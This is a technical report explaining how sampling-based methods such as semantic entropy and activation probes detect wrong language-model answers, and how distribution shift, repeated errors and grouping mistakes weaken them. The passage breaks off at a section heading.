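# Detecting unreliable language model answers under distribution shift: sampled responses compared with internal activations

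## What a detector of unreliable answers does, and what distribution shift changes

A large language model's wrong answers read as fluently as its right ones. A detector of unreliable answers scores how likely each answer is to be wrong, so that an operator can withhold the answer, attach a warning or pass the question to a person. Sampling-based methods draw several answers to the same question and score how much they disagree. Probes are small classifiers that take as input the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. Developers build or tune both kinds of detector on a particular collection of questions, but users later ask different ones. Distribution shift is the difference between the data used to develop a system and the data it receives in use.

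Suppose a company runs a question-answering assistant on a small open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. The company builds a detector using trivia questions about capitals, film directors and the dates of battles, and it works well. The model and the detector stay the same, but after a clinic links to the assistant from its website, users start asking about drugs and infections.

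Distribution shift most visibly changes how often the model is right. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) tested four open-weight models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on three sets of questions: TriviaQA (general knowledge), BioASQ (biomedical questions based on research abstracts) and MedicalQA (medical multiple-choice questions rewritten so that the model has to supply the answer itself). Llama 3.2 3B answered 64.2%, 48.3% and 22.0% correctly. The other three models' accuracy fell in the same order, to between 17.3% and 23.3% on MedicalQA. These are small models, and a larger one would probably start higher and might fall less. But for a company using Llama 3.2 3B, a shift from questions like TriviaQA's to questions like MedicalQA's would raise the share of wrong answers from roughly one in three to nearly four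 in five, and the company would need to know whether the detector's scores still pick them out.

### Tokens, temperature and hidden states

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of one, often three or four characters long. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (Pesaranghader and Li, 2026) gives the example of a sentence about what the Bank of Canada will do to interest rates, where the next word is "raise" with probability 0.6, "cut" with 0.3 and "hold" with 0.1. Entropy measures how spread out such a distribution is. It is the sum of −p log p over the options, which is about 0.90 here and would be 0 if one word had all the probability.

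The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the tokens before it. Three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 give 0.36. This product shrinks as answers get longer, so researchers often use the average log-probability per token instead.

Temperature controls how random the choice of token is. A temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. At T = 1 the probabilities in the bank example don't change. At T = 0.5 they become roughly 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and as T approaches zero the model always chooses the most likely token. This produces the greedy answer, which in principle is the same on every run. Experiments on detectors usually need both a low and a higher temperature. Phillips and colleagues generated one answer at T = 0.1, which they graded, and ten more at T = 1, only to show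 how much the answers vary.

A probe uses the vectors a language model computes internally. The model is a stack of layers. Each token enters as a vector, a long list of numbers, and each layer recomputes that vector using the vectors of the tokens before it. The top layer's vector determines the probabilities for the next token. The vector at one layer for one token is a hidden state, and in models of this size it holds a few thousand numbers. Training a probe therefore requires choosing a layer and a token. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) tried the last token of the question, before the model has written anything, and the last token of the finished answer. Using the question's last token could let the assistant decline a question without computing an answer. Sampling requires generating several extra answers per question but needs only the model's text, while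 a probe adds almost no computation per question but needs access to the model's internals.

### What counts as a wrong answer

Nearly all of this research counts an answer as wrong if it disagrees with a reference answer. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, ask a second language model whether the first model's greedy answer means the same as the reference, and record a yes or a no. Lin and Dong (2026), in *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering*, require the rule for correctness to stay fixed from before anyone chooses a threshold until the end of the evaluation. If the rule changes in between, the test measures a different error rate from the one the operator aimed for.

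This kind of label doesn't record why an answer is wrong, and the reason affects what evidence a detector can use. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) single out answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, that is, dependent on irrelevant details such as the random seed. In their example, a model is asked for the target of the drug Sotorasib. Given identical instructions, it sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D, which is not.

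*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains where many such errors come from. Some facts, such as a stranger's birthday, can't be predicted from the rest of the training text, so a model that has seen such a fact only once or never can do little better than guess. In the paper's idealised setting, a model's error rate on such facts after the first stage of training should be at least about the fraction of them that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training can teach it to decline instead of guessing.

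Other errors come from the training data. Kalai and colleagues classify these as "garbage in, garbage out", and they include common misconceptions that the model learned and reproduces. A model trained on a thousand web pages with the same mistaken medical advice tends to give the same wrong answer each time.

Random fabrications tend to vary between samples, while learned errors tend to repeat. Tan and colleagues draw 15 samples at temperature 0.5 and call a wrong greedy answer a self-consistent error if every sample matches it in meaning. On four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, a score based on disagreement did about as well as chance at telling these errors from correct answers. This result nearly follows from the definition, which includes only errors whose samples agree. Probes still separated many of the self-consistent errors from correct answers, though less well than they did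 other errors, so hidden states can carry some trace of a mistake that the sampled text doesn't show.

However, the cause of an error only loosely predicts the trace it leaves. Tan and colleagues define self-consistent errors by behaviour and leave their causes open. Kalai and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3, asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, answered "2" or "3" over ten trials. These wrong answers varied even though the model had no gap in its knowledge of the alphabet. This report therefore uses "unreliable answer" for any wrong or unsupported answer, whatever the cause.

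### From a score to a decision

Suppose the assistant answers 100 trivia questions and gets 64 right and 36 wrong, which is about the accuracy of Llama 3.2 3B. A hypothetical detector gives each answer a score between 0 and 1, and the operator flags every answer that scores above a threshold of 0.5. If this flags 27 of the 36 wrong answers and 16 of the 64 right ones, the true positive rate is 27/36, or 75%, and the false positive rate is 16/64, or 25%. Lowering the threshold can raise these rates but cannot reduce them.

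AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises a detector's performance across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer scores higher than a randomly chosen right one. For example, if two wrong answers score 0.9 and 0.4 and three right ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the wrong answer scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Scoring answers at random would give an AUROC of 0.5 on average. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so adding 0.2 to every score leaves it unchanged, although a threshold of 0.5 might no longer work well. Making wrong answers more common also leaves it unchanged, provided that the distributions of scores for right and wrong answers stay the same.

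Selective prediction means answering only when the score is below the threshold. In the example, the assistant answers 57 of the 100 questions, so its coverage is 57%. Nine of those 57 answers are wrong, so the residual risk is 16%, compared with 36% without a detector. The assistant also withholds 16 correct answers.

To choose the threshold, the operator needs a calibration set of questions with the model's answers, the detector's scores and labels for which answers were correct. Phillips and colleagues choose the highest threshold at which the error rate among accepted calibration answers stays within a target. Suppose ten calibration answers are sorted from the lowest score to the highest, and the fifth, eighth, ninth and tenth are wrong. With a target of 20%, the operator can accept the first seven, which contain one error (14%). Accepting the eighth would raise the error rate to 25%.

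On familiar questions, this kind of procedure can come close to its target error rate. Lin and Dong tested a more careful version on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B with a target of 15%. They report average error rates of 14.3% on conversational questions and 13.8% on medical multiple-choice questions, while keeping 46.2% and 58.7% of the answers, respectively. Their method relies on exchangeability, roughly the assumption that the calibration questions and the live ones come from the same source, so that shuffling them together would make no difference. A threshold set on trivia violates that assumption as soon as it is applied to the clinic's questions.

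### Three bodies of data an input can depart from

"Out of distribution" is incomplete unless we say which distribution we mean. A clinic question can differ from the language model's training data, the detector's training data, or the calibration set without differing from all three.

In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) describe an early experiment that changed the detector's training data while keeping the question-answering model fixed. They trained a model based on BERT, a small predecessor of today's systems, on questions about Wikipedia passages, and tested it on an equal mix of such questions and questions from an unfamiliar dataset. With the model's top probability as the measure of confidence, the system could answer only 48.2% of the questions at 80% accuracy, because that probability was too high on unfamiliar inputs. A separate detector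 trained only on the Wikipedia questions raised coverage to 53.7%. Adding training examples from a third dataset that was not in the test raised it to 56.1%. Because the underlying model was the same in all three cases, this last gain came entirely from the detector's additional training data. Kamath and colleagues calculated these coverages directly from the test results, so the experiment does not test whether a threshold chosen on a calibration set would carry over.

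Whether a language model answers correctly depends most on its training data. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) links a model's accuracy on a factual question to the number of training documents related to that question, in models of up to 176 billion parameters. By this measure, a question about a rare metabolic disorder may be unusual, unlike a question about what insulin does.

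The detector's training data is separate from the language model's. The insulin question is new to a probe trained on trivia, no matter how many documents about insulin were in the language model's training data. An obscure trivia question, such as who edited a forgotten film, closely resembles the probe's training examples, but the language model's training data contains hardly any text about it.

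A sampling-based method has no detector training data. It computes its score from the sampled answers to each question, which is the main reason to expect it to generalize better than a probe. It still depends on the language model's training data, since disagreement reveals an error only where that training left the model giving inconsistent answers. It also depends on the calibration set, because the threshold for acceptable disagreement was set on trivia questions.

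Kamath and colleagues point out that models often answer a fair share of unfamiliar questions correctly, so an assistant that refused all of them would refuse too many.

### Covariate, prevalence and concept shift

The other way to sort shifts is by what changes. Here, x is a question together with the model's answer, and y is whether that answer is wrong. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives concise versions of the standard definitions.

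In covariate shift, the distribution p(x) changes while p(y | x) stays the same. The clinic's visitors ask about antibiotics, whereas the old users asked about film directors, but any answer that was wrong last month is still wrong this month.

Prevalence shift is a change in p(y), here the share of wrong answers. The term is common in medical AI, where *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026) uses it for a change in how frequent a disease is between development and deployment. In the assistant's case, the share of wrong answers rises from 36% to 78%, and that change alone can make a previously tuned threshold unsuitable.

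The strict textbook version also requires p(x | y) to stay fixed, meaning that wrong answers become more common but otherwise look as they did before. If that were true, AUROC would not change, so the results of Phillips and colleagues allow a rough check. For semantic entropy, a sampling-based score that needs no training, AUROC fell from 0.884 on TriviaQA to 0.688 on MedicalQA with Llama 3.2 3B, and by the same amount with Qwen3 4B. With Gemma 3 4B and Ministral 8B it fell by only about 0.05, which is within the noise for test sets of 150 questions. So for at least two of the four models, medical errors were more frequent and harder to tell from correct answers.

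Concept shift is a change in p(y | x): the same answer to the same question stops being correct, or starts to be. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) gives the example of a model trained before 2023 that still places the footballer Lionel Messi at Paris Saint-Germain after his move to Inter Miami. *Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) gives a clinical example. A 2011 systematic review found too little evidence to determine whether long-term antibiotic use helps prevent repeat urinary tract infections in children, but the 2019 update concluded that it may reduce the risk, though perhaps only slightly. If an assistant still gives the 2011 conclusion, the question, its hidden states and its sampled answers are all the same as before, so its detector score cannot change.

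Vladika and colleagues found 512 such reversals among 1,535 medical questions that reviewers had revisited, so the problem is not rare. It is less clear how strongly models favor the older verdict. Across eight models, from 7-billion-parameter ones to GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, between 32% and 41% of answers matched it, but with only three possible verdicts, random guessing would match it about a third of the time.

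A second form of concept shift, which matters more for detectors, appears when x is the score alone. In the trivia example, 16% of the answers scoring below 0.5 were wrong. That figure will be higher for the clinic's questions because the model gets more of them wrong, and higher still if medical errors tend to score lower than trivia errors did. This can happen even if the facts of medicine have not changed. An operator who reads the questions would see covariate shift, but one who logs only scores and outcomes would see concept shift, because a score of 0.3 no longer carries the same risk of error.

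## How disagreement among sampled answers reveals errors

Sampling-based methods rely on the assumption that a model will repeat an answer it has learned and give varying answers otherwise. In an example from Kossen and colleagues, a model asked for the capital of France will produce "Paris, Paris, Paris" if it has learned the answer, but might produce "Naples, Rome, Berlin" if it hasn't.

One explanation for why disagreement reveals errors is that models are reasonably well calibrated, meaning that the share of samples containing an answer is close to the chance that it is right. If this held exactly, an answer that appeared in six of ten samples would be right 60% of the time. A detector doesn't need exact calibration, only for wrong answers to come with more disagreement than right ones on average.

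Sampled answers can disagree even when all of them are correct. If someone asks for the name of a drug that lowers blood pressure, a model may give a different correct drug each time. A model can also repeat the same wrong answer, which is called a self-consistent error and leaves no disagreement to measure.

### Semantic entropy, step by step

Comparing the sampled answers as strings of text overstates how much they disagree. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are three strings with one meaning. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023, avoids this problem by grouping the answers by meaning first. Farquhar and colleagues compute it as follows:

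1. Draw N answers to the same question. They use N = 10 and a temperature of 1. They also draw one answer at a temperature of 0.1, and this is the one they grade as right or wrong.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each entails the other, so that if either is true, the other must be true as well.
3. Estimate the probability p of each group.
4. Compute the entropy over the groups, −Σ p ln p.

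Step 2 needs a second model to judge entailment. Farquhar and colleagues tried DeBERTa-large, a fairly small model trained for this task, and settled on GPT-3.5, whose judgments agreed well with those of human raters. The entailment model needs the question as well as the answers, because "Paris" alone is not a claim and can't entail anything. The grouping program takes the answers one at a time, compares each with the first member of every existing group, and starts a new group if none matches. Ten answers with ten different meanings take 45 comparisons, each of which checks entailment in up to two directions.

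Two-way entailment is a strict test. "1 October 1998" entails "1998", but not the other way round. When Llama 2 70B answered a question about the launch of BSkyB's digital service, some samples gave the full date and others only the year. The method put these in separate groups and so flagged a correct answer. Whether the date and the year count as the same answer depends on what the user wanted to know, and the entailment model doesn't have that information.

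The simplest estimate for step 3 is a group's share of the samples, n/N, where n is the number of answers in the group. Farquhar and colleagues call this version discrete semantic entropy. Suppose a visitor to the clinic's website asks how many days to take an antibiotic, and the assistant's ten samples consist of six that mean seven days, three that mean five days and one that means ten days. The probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the entropy is

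−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats.

A nat is the unit of entropy for natural logarithms. Ten answers with the same meaning would score 0, and ten answers with ten different meanings would score ln 10, or about 2.30, the highest possible score for ten samples. The formula in Kossen and colleagues' paper mistakenly divides n by K, the number of groups, instead of by N. In the antibiotic example K is 3, so the formula would give "probabilities" of 2, 1 and 1/3.

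The other version of step 3 uses the probabilities that the model assigned to the sampled answers. To correct for length, Farquhar and colleagues weight each answer by the exponential of its average log-probability per token. A three-token answer with a total probability of 0.36 gets a weight of 0.71, the cube root of 0.36. They then add up the weights in each group and divide each sum by the total over all groups. If each seven-day answer has a weight of 0.8, each five-day answer 0.5 and the ten-day answer 0.3, the group weights are 4.8, 1.5 and 0.3. These become probabilities of 0.727, 0.227 and 0.045, and the entropy falls from 0.90 to 0.71 because the model gave the minority answers lower probabilities, so they count for less.

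In Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, the two versions performed about equally well, which helps operators whose interface to the model returns only text.

### The 2024 results

Farquhar and colleagues published the main test of semantic entropy in *Nature* in June 2024. They used six chat models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The models answered 400 test questions from each of five datasets, which covered trivia, Wikipedia facts, biomedicine, Google searches and school arithmetic. Some of the datasets include passages that contain the answers, but the researchers left these out because the models made too few mistakes with them to study.

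Across the 30 combinations of model and question set, semantic entropy averaged an AUROC of 0.790. Entropy without grouping by meaning reached 0.691, so grouping accounts for much of the method's success. A classifier trained on the model's final hidden state reached 0.687, and P(True), in which the model is given its own sampled answers and asked whether the main one is true, reached 0.698. Semantic entropy's average stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 for every model family and size, with no sign that it worked only on the weaker models. An AUROC of 0.79 still means that in about one of every five pairs of a right and a wrong answer, the right answer gets the higher entropy.

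Farquhar and colleagues regard these figures as a lower bound on how well the method detects arbitrary errors, because the test also counted consistent mistakes, which semantic entropy isn't designed to detect. But an operator wants to catch both kinds of error, and for that purpose 0.79 doesn't understate the method's performance. The figure also comes from models released in 2023.

Longer texts need extra steps, because a paragraph can be partly right. The study tested these steps on biographies that GPT-4 wrote of 21 people with Wikipedia pages but little other coverage online. The procedure split the biographies into 150 factual claims and had a language model write questions that each claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three more times. Each claim's score was the average, across its questions, of the semantic entropy of these answers together with the original claim.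 This gave a higher AUROC than P(True) or asking GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true. However, the sample of biographies was small, and P(True) had slightly higher accuracy once the detectors had rejected more than 20% of the claims.

### SelfCheckGPT and EigenScore

SelfCheckGPT (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) takes a more direct route with long answers. According to *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025), it draws n + 1 responses and checks each sentence of the first against each of the others. If a biography gives a birth year of 1931 and four of five further biographies give other years, that sentence is suspect, while a sentence about the person's profession that all five support is not. However, another biography may not mention the birth year at all, which is neither agreement nor disagreement. Farquhar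 and colleagues wrote questions for each claim to get around this problem.

Checking one response against the others gives a score for that response, whereas semantic entropy gives one score for the whole question. In the antibiotic example, semantic entropy is 0.90 whether the visitor sees "seven days" or "ten days", but four of the ten samples disagree with "seven days" and nine disagree with "ten days". McCabe and colleagues report that semantic entropy and its successors have consistently done better than SelfCheckGPT in earlier comparisons, even though scoring individual responses seems like an advantage.

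EigenScore (Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses both of this report's signals, because it compares the hidden states of sampled answers instead of their text. According to *Beyond Semantic Entropy* (Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman, 2025), it uses the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix of the answers' embeddings. Each answer supplies one vector, and the eigenvalues measure how far the vectors spread along independent directions. The eigenvalues are close to zero when the vectors are nearly the same, and several are large when the vectors point in many different directions.

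EigenScore needs several sampled answers and access to the model's internal activations, but unlike a probe, it doesn't need a trained classifier. It also clips extreme values in the vectors to try to catch errors that the model repeats with confidence. The clipping threshold needs tuning, and one tuned on trivia may not suit the clinic's questions.

### What too few samples do to the estimate

Every extra sample means generating another answer, so much of the work in 2025 and 2026 has focused on getting the same signal from fewer samples. However, small samples make entropy look too low. If a model gives two answers with equal probability, the true entropy is ln 2, or about 0.69. Two samples will agree half the time, for an estimate of 0, and differ half the time, for an estimate of 0.69. The average estimate is therefore 0.35, half the true value. The counting version assigns zero probability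 to any meaning missing from the sample.

McCabe and colleagues measured this bias on five models of 3.8 to 12 billion parameters. The true entropy is unknown, so they used the probability-weighted version with 100 samples in its place. On HotpotQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the mean squared error of the ten-sample counting version was between 0.09 and 0.68, depending on the model. On the biomedical questions of BioASQ, it was between 1.64 and 2.04. This is a typical error of about 1.3 to 1.4 nats, in an estimate that can be at most 2.30. BioASQ questions can have as many as 15 reference answers, which leaves more meanings for ten samples to miss. A shift from general-knowledge to medical questions can therefore change the size of the bias.

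Ecologists have the same problem when they estimate the diversity of a population from a small sample, and McCabe and colleagues use their solution. The share of samples whose meaning appears only once is an estimate of the chance that the next sample will have a new meaning. This share is 1/10 in the antibiotic example, so the Chao-Shen estimator reduces the three probabilities by a tenth, to 0.54, 0.27 and 0.09. It then divides each term of the entropy by the chance that a group of that probability would appear in ten samples, which gives extra weight to rare groups. The estimate rises from 0.90 to 1.06. McCabe and colleagues' variant also works when all ten answers differ, where the Chao-Shen formula fails. The variant cut the error on BioASQ to between 0.69 and 0.83.

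More accurate entropy estimates have improved error detection less than the gains in accuracy would suggest. McCabe and Huang (2026) propose another correction to these estimates in *SENECA*. In simulations with ten samples and 20 to 50 equally likely labels, it reduced the typical error from 1.39 to 0.49 nats. They then used it to detect wrong answers from five language models of 3.8 to 32 billion parameters, on six sets of questions. Their basic version and four older corrections all had a higher average AUROC than either standard version of semantic entropy, but the averages for these five methods were within 0.0006 of each other.

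One likely reason is that AUROC measures only how answers are ranked, and a correction that raises the scores of right and wrong answers by similar amounts hardly changes that ranking. In both papers, some of the best detectors estimated how many different meanings the model could produce, rather than entropy. A corrected entropy might be more useful to an operator who applies one fixed threshold to several kinds of question, since the bias differs from one kind to another, but neither paper tests this.

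### Getting more from each sample

Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025), in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, had more success with very small samples. Their Bayesian method starts with a prior belief about how probability is spread over the possible meanings, updates it with the samples, and calculates the average entropy under the updated belief. With three possible meanings and a flat prior, two samples that agree give an estimate of 0.78, and two that disagree give 0.88. Calculating entropy directly from the counts would give 0 and 0.69. The Bayesian estimates are closer together because two samples are weak evidence.

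The method also uses the probabilities of the sampled answers. If the model assigns a probability of 0.95 to the exact string "Paris", all other meanings share at most 0.05, and with three possible meanings the entropy can't exceed 0.23. The method can therefore produce a useful score from a single sample.

Ciosek and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral Small 24B on four sets of questions. Averaged over the twelve combinations of model and question set, the counting version's AUROC was 0.68 with two samples and 0.76 with five. The Bayesian estimate reached 0.75 and 0.78, so its advantage was much smaller with five samples. Overall, they report that the Bayesian estimate needs 59% as many samples as the standard method for the same AUROC.

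The number of samples can also vary between questions. Ciosek and colleagues keep sampling until the variance of their belief about the entropy falls below a chosen level, so hard questions get more samples than easy ones. (Their paper prints the inequality in this stopping rule the wrong way round.) They expect this to do better than using a fixed number of samples per question, given the same average number.

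Ciosek and colleagues set the prior on the number of meanings using 200 questions from the same set as the test questions. These questions need no correctness labels, but they make the detector depend on development data, which the plain counting version doesn't need. A prior learned from trivia could be wrong after a shift to biomedical questions, where the model's answers may have many more possible meanings. The experiments didn't cover such a shift.

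### Graded similarity

Another line of work treats similarity in meaning as a matter of degree. Nguyen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.83 between answer length and the number of groups for Llama 3.1 8B on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles. Longer answers differ in more details, so fewer of them entail each other. Once every sample is in its own group, the counting version gives the same maximum score regardless of the answers' content.

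For example, "1 October 1998", "October 1998" and "1998" would form three groups, as would "Naples", "Rome" and "Berlin". Both sets score ln 3, or 1.10, although the dates are compatible and the cities are not. Nguyen and colleagues replace the groups with a similarity f between every pair of answers and compute

−(1/N) Σᵢ ln Σⱼ exp(f(aᵢ, aⱼ)/τ),

where τ is a scaling constant. Suppose that τ is 1, each answer has a similarity of 1 to itself, the dates have similarities of 0.8 to each other, and the cities 0.1. The dates then score −1.97 and the cities −1.60. The higher score still indicates more disagreement, and the negative sign doesn't matter. With a suitable choice of f, the formula reduces to the counting version of semantic entropy.

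On five sets of questions, this score had a higher average AUROC than semantic entropy with both Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-3 Mini (3.8 billion parameters). The measure f can be the overlap in wording, the output of an entailment model or the similarity of sentence embeddings, and the choice matters. For example, "KRAS G12C" and "KRAS G12D" overlap almost completely in wording, but Sotorasib targets only the first. A measure that treats them as near-duplicates would hide the disagreement the detector relies on.

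### Temperature

Sampling temperature affects all of these scores. In the earlier Bank of Canada example, the entropy is 0.90 at T = 1. It falls to 0.59 at T = 0.5 and rises to 1.04 at T = 2, close to the maximum of 1.10 for three options. The model is the same in each case. An operator who changes the temperature therefore has to choose a new threshold, even if the questions stay the same.

Detection works best at a moderate sampling temperature. If the temperature is too low, a model that is guessing repeats its most likely guess, and if it is too high, even well-learned answers vary. Nguyen and colleagues found that their score did worse at 0.5 and at 2.0 than at temperatures in between. More samples also helped, although at low temperatures the improvement levelled off at about ten. They tested only one model, Llama 3.1 8B, on one set of questions. Farquhar and colleagues say their results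 were not particularly sensitive to the details of sampling, so it is unclear how precisely these settings need to be tuned.

Disagreement among samples may be a less reliable sign of error in very small models. In *HalluScan*, Cherif (2026) computed semantic entropy from five samples at a temperature of 0.7, for four models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. Across all questions combined, right answers had slightly higher entropy than wrong ones, the reverse of what the method assumes. Cherif attributes this to the models converging on common misconceptions when they were wrong and phrasing correct answers in more varied ways.

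The evidence for this reversal is weak. It comes from one run with 50 questions in each of three domains, and the reversal doesn't occur in every model. With Qwen2.5 3B on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.307 after Cherif reversed the scores, so the original scores would have given 0.693. The models got 93% of the TruthfulQA answers wrong, which leaves an average of only three or four correct answers per model to compare with the wrong ones.

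## Where sampling-based detection fails on new inputs

Sampling-based methods aren't trained on labelled answers, so there is good reason to expect them to remain reliable on new inputs. Kossen and colleagues therefore treat semantic entropy as unaffected when they test detectors on unfamiliar question sets.

In one experiment by Kossen and colleagues, semantic entropy changed with the input. Each TriviaQA question comes with a passage from which the answer is easy to extract. They usually leave the passage out, but here they gave it to Llama 2 7B. The model's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and its mean semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50, without anyone retraining or adjusting the detector.

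The experiment doesn't establish whether semantic entropy could still pick out the 22% of answers that were wrong, because a mean over all questions doesn't show which answers scored high. The experiment also used helpful passages. If the clinic's assistant retrieved an outdated guideline, the model might well repeat the outdated advice in every sample, and entropy would fall as it does with a helpful passage.

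New inputs can change the overall level of the scores or the ranking of the answers. Suppose two wrong answers score 1.6 and 1.2, three right ones score 0.8, 0.4 and 0, and the detector flags any answer above 1. If every score halves, the AUROC is still 1, but the detector no longer flags either wrong answer. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 fixes this. If instead only the second wrong answer's score changes, from 1.2 to 0, the AUROC falls to 0.58, and no threshold can flag that answer without also flagging all the right ones.

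### Wrong answers that don't vary

Self-consistent errors, the wrong answers that a model repeats in every sample, are the main reason detectors fail to rank right answers above wrong ones. To test detectors on these errors, Tan and colleagues built two test sets for each model, with the same number of wrong answers in each. One set contained right answers and self-consistent errors. In the other, the errors all varied between samples. The questions came from TriviaQA and from SciQ, a set of science questions. The models were Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and 14B, and a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model.

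This table gives the average AUROC over the eight combinations of model and question set. "Answer probability" is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, and P(True) is the probability the model assigns to "true" when asked whether its answer is correct.

| Detector | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Answer probability | 0.75 | 0.56 |
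| P(True) | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Probe trained on the same question set | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Probe trained on the other question set | 0.89 | 0.75 |

Semantic entropy goes from the best of the three untrained detectors to the worst. Its AUROC can fall below 0.5 because some right answers vary a little across samples. If every self-consistent error scores 0 and a share q of the right answers also scores 0, a wrong answer never scores higher than a right one and ties with it in a share q of comparisons. A tie counts as half, so the AUROC is q/2. Two of the eight results were slightly above 0.5, which can happen if the wrong answers vary in a fresh set of samples.

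Every other type of detector also did worse on self-consistent errors, so switching away from sampling reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The probes' performance dropped least when their training questions came from the same set as the test questions. Tan and colleagues also tried adding a probe on a second model's hidden states, because different models often repeat different mistakes.

Larger models don't seem to make fewer self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues counted errors in five Qwen2.5 models of 3 to 72 billion parameters and four Llama models of 1 to 70 billion. Errors that varied between samples were much rarer in the larger models, but self-consistent errors were about as common or slightly more common.

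A more accurate model can therefore have a worse detector. Suppose a small model gets 35 of 100 questions wrong, a larger one gets 15 wrong, and five of each model's errors are self-consistent. Self-consistent errors are then one in seven of the small model's errors but one in three of the larger model's. If correct answers keep the same scores, the overall AUROC is the average of the AUROCs for self-consistent errors and other errors, weighted by how common each kind is. With the table's values for semantic entropy, it would be 0.82 for the small model and 0.74 for the larger one.

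Sampling-based detection misses errors that a model repeats in every sample, and the share of such errors differs widely between sets of questions. Li, Dai and Li (2026), in *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, found that Llama 3 8B gave identical answers in all ten samples for about 12% of its errors on SQuAD. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) used a looser test, whether all the samples had the same meaning. This was true of 39% of the errors on AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous questions, and 99% of the errors on a set of financial summaries. Semantic entropy is 0 when all the samples have the same meaning, so almost every error on the summaries would score 0. The samples may be so alike because a summary has to follow a given text, even when it misreports that text.

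Raising the sampling temperature helps only partly. *HACK* (2025) found low-entropy errors in Mistral models at a temperature of 1, and more at 0.5. In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) drew five samples for each of 50 TruthfulQA questions. All five samples fell into one group for 62% of the questions at a temperature of 0.3 and for 38% at 1.5. These figures include correct answers, which should agree.

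A repeated error sometimes shows up in the token probabilities, because a model can write the same answer each time while giving some of its tokens only moderate probability. *From Tokens to Semantics* looked at questions whose samples all fell into one group. On six of seven datasets, a score based on token probabilities had a higher median for wrong answers than for right ones. However, between 21% and 56% of the wrong answers scored below the median for right answers, compared with about half for a useless score. Liu reports an AUROC of 0.60 for token entropy on single-group questions, close to the 0.56 for answer probability on Tan and colleagues' self-consistent errors. Token probabilities are therefore a weak signal on these questions, where semantic entropy provides none.

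### When the grouping model misjudges meaning

New inputs can also differ from the training data of the model that groups answers by meaning. Suppose five samples recommend paracetamol and five recommend acetaminophen, which are two names for the same drug. The entropy should be 0, but a grouping model that hasn't learned that the names are equivalent would put the answers in two groups, giving an entropy of 0.69.

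The grouping model can also hide a real disagreement by merging answers with different meanings. "Hyperkalaemia" means too much potassium in the blood and "hypokalaemia" means too little, but the words differ by only two letters. If five of ten samples give each diagnosis and the grouping model merges them, the entropy is 0 instead of 0.69. A grouping model trained mostly on English could make both kinds of mistake more often in other languages.

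If the grouping model splits answers too readily on every question, uncertainty scores rise overall, and a higher threshold may be enough to correct for this. If it does so only for certain terms, some right answers get higher uncertainty scores than wrong ones, so the scores rank answers less accurately. A clinic's questions would probably cause this uneven failure, because only some mention drugs with several names.

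Grouping models can split equivalent answers even in everyday English. In Liu's example, all ten sampled answers to a question about what happens if you eat watermelon seeds were that the seeds pass through the body harmlessly, but each answer included different details. Such answers can fail the two-way entailment test, as the full date and the year did in the BSkyB example. For 30 questions where a method based on sentence embeddings had put all ten answers in one group, Liu found that DeBERTa's rate of two-way entailment averaged only 19%.

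Liu also computed semantic entropy on 200 TruthfulQA questions with three versions of DeBERTa, ranging from 70 to 435 million parameters. The AUROC was about 0.50 to 0.51 with all three, so a larger grouping model didn't help. The questions and labels may explain this result as much as the grouping does. TruthfulQA targets common misconceptions, which models tend to repeat, and Liu's labels came from Llama 3.2 3B, which agreed only moderately with the reference answers. The questions were also general, so the experiment doesn't show how much specialist vocabulary would add to the problem.

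An evaluation can hide grouping failures if the same model groups the sampled responses and grades the answers. Li and colleagues use DeBERTa to grade answers whose wording differs from the reference. A grader that failed to match "acetaminophen" with "paracetamol" would mark a correct answer wrong. If the same model did the grouping, it would also give that answer a high entropy, and the evaluation would wrongly count this as a detected error.

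### How many answers a question allows

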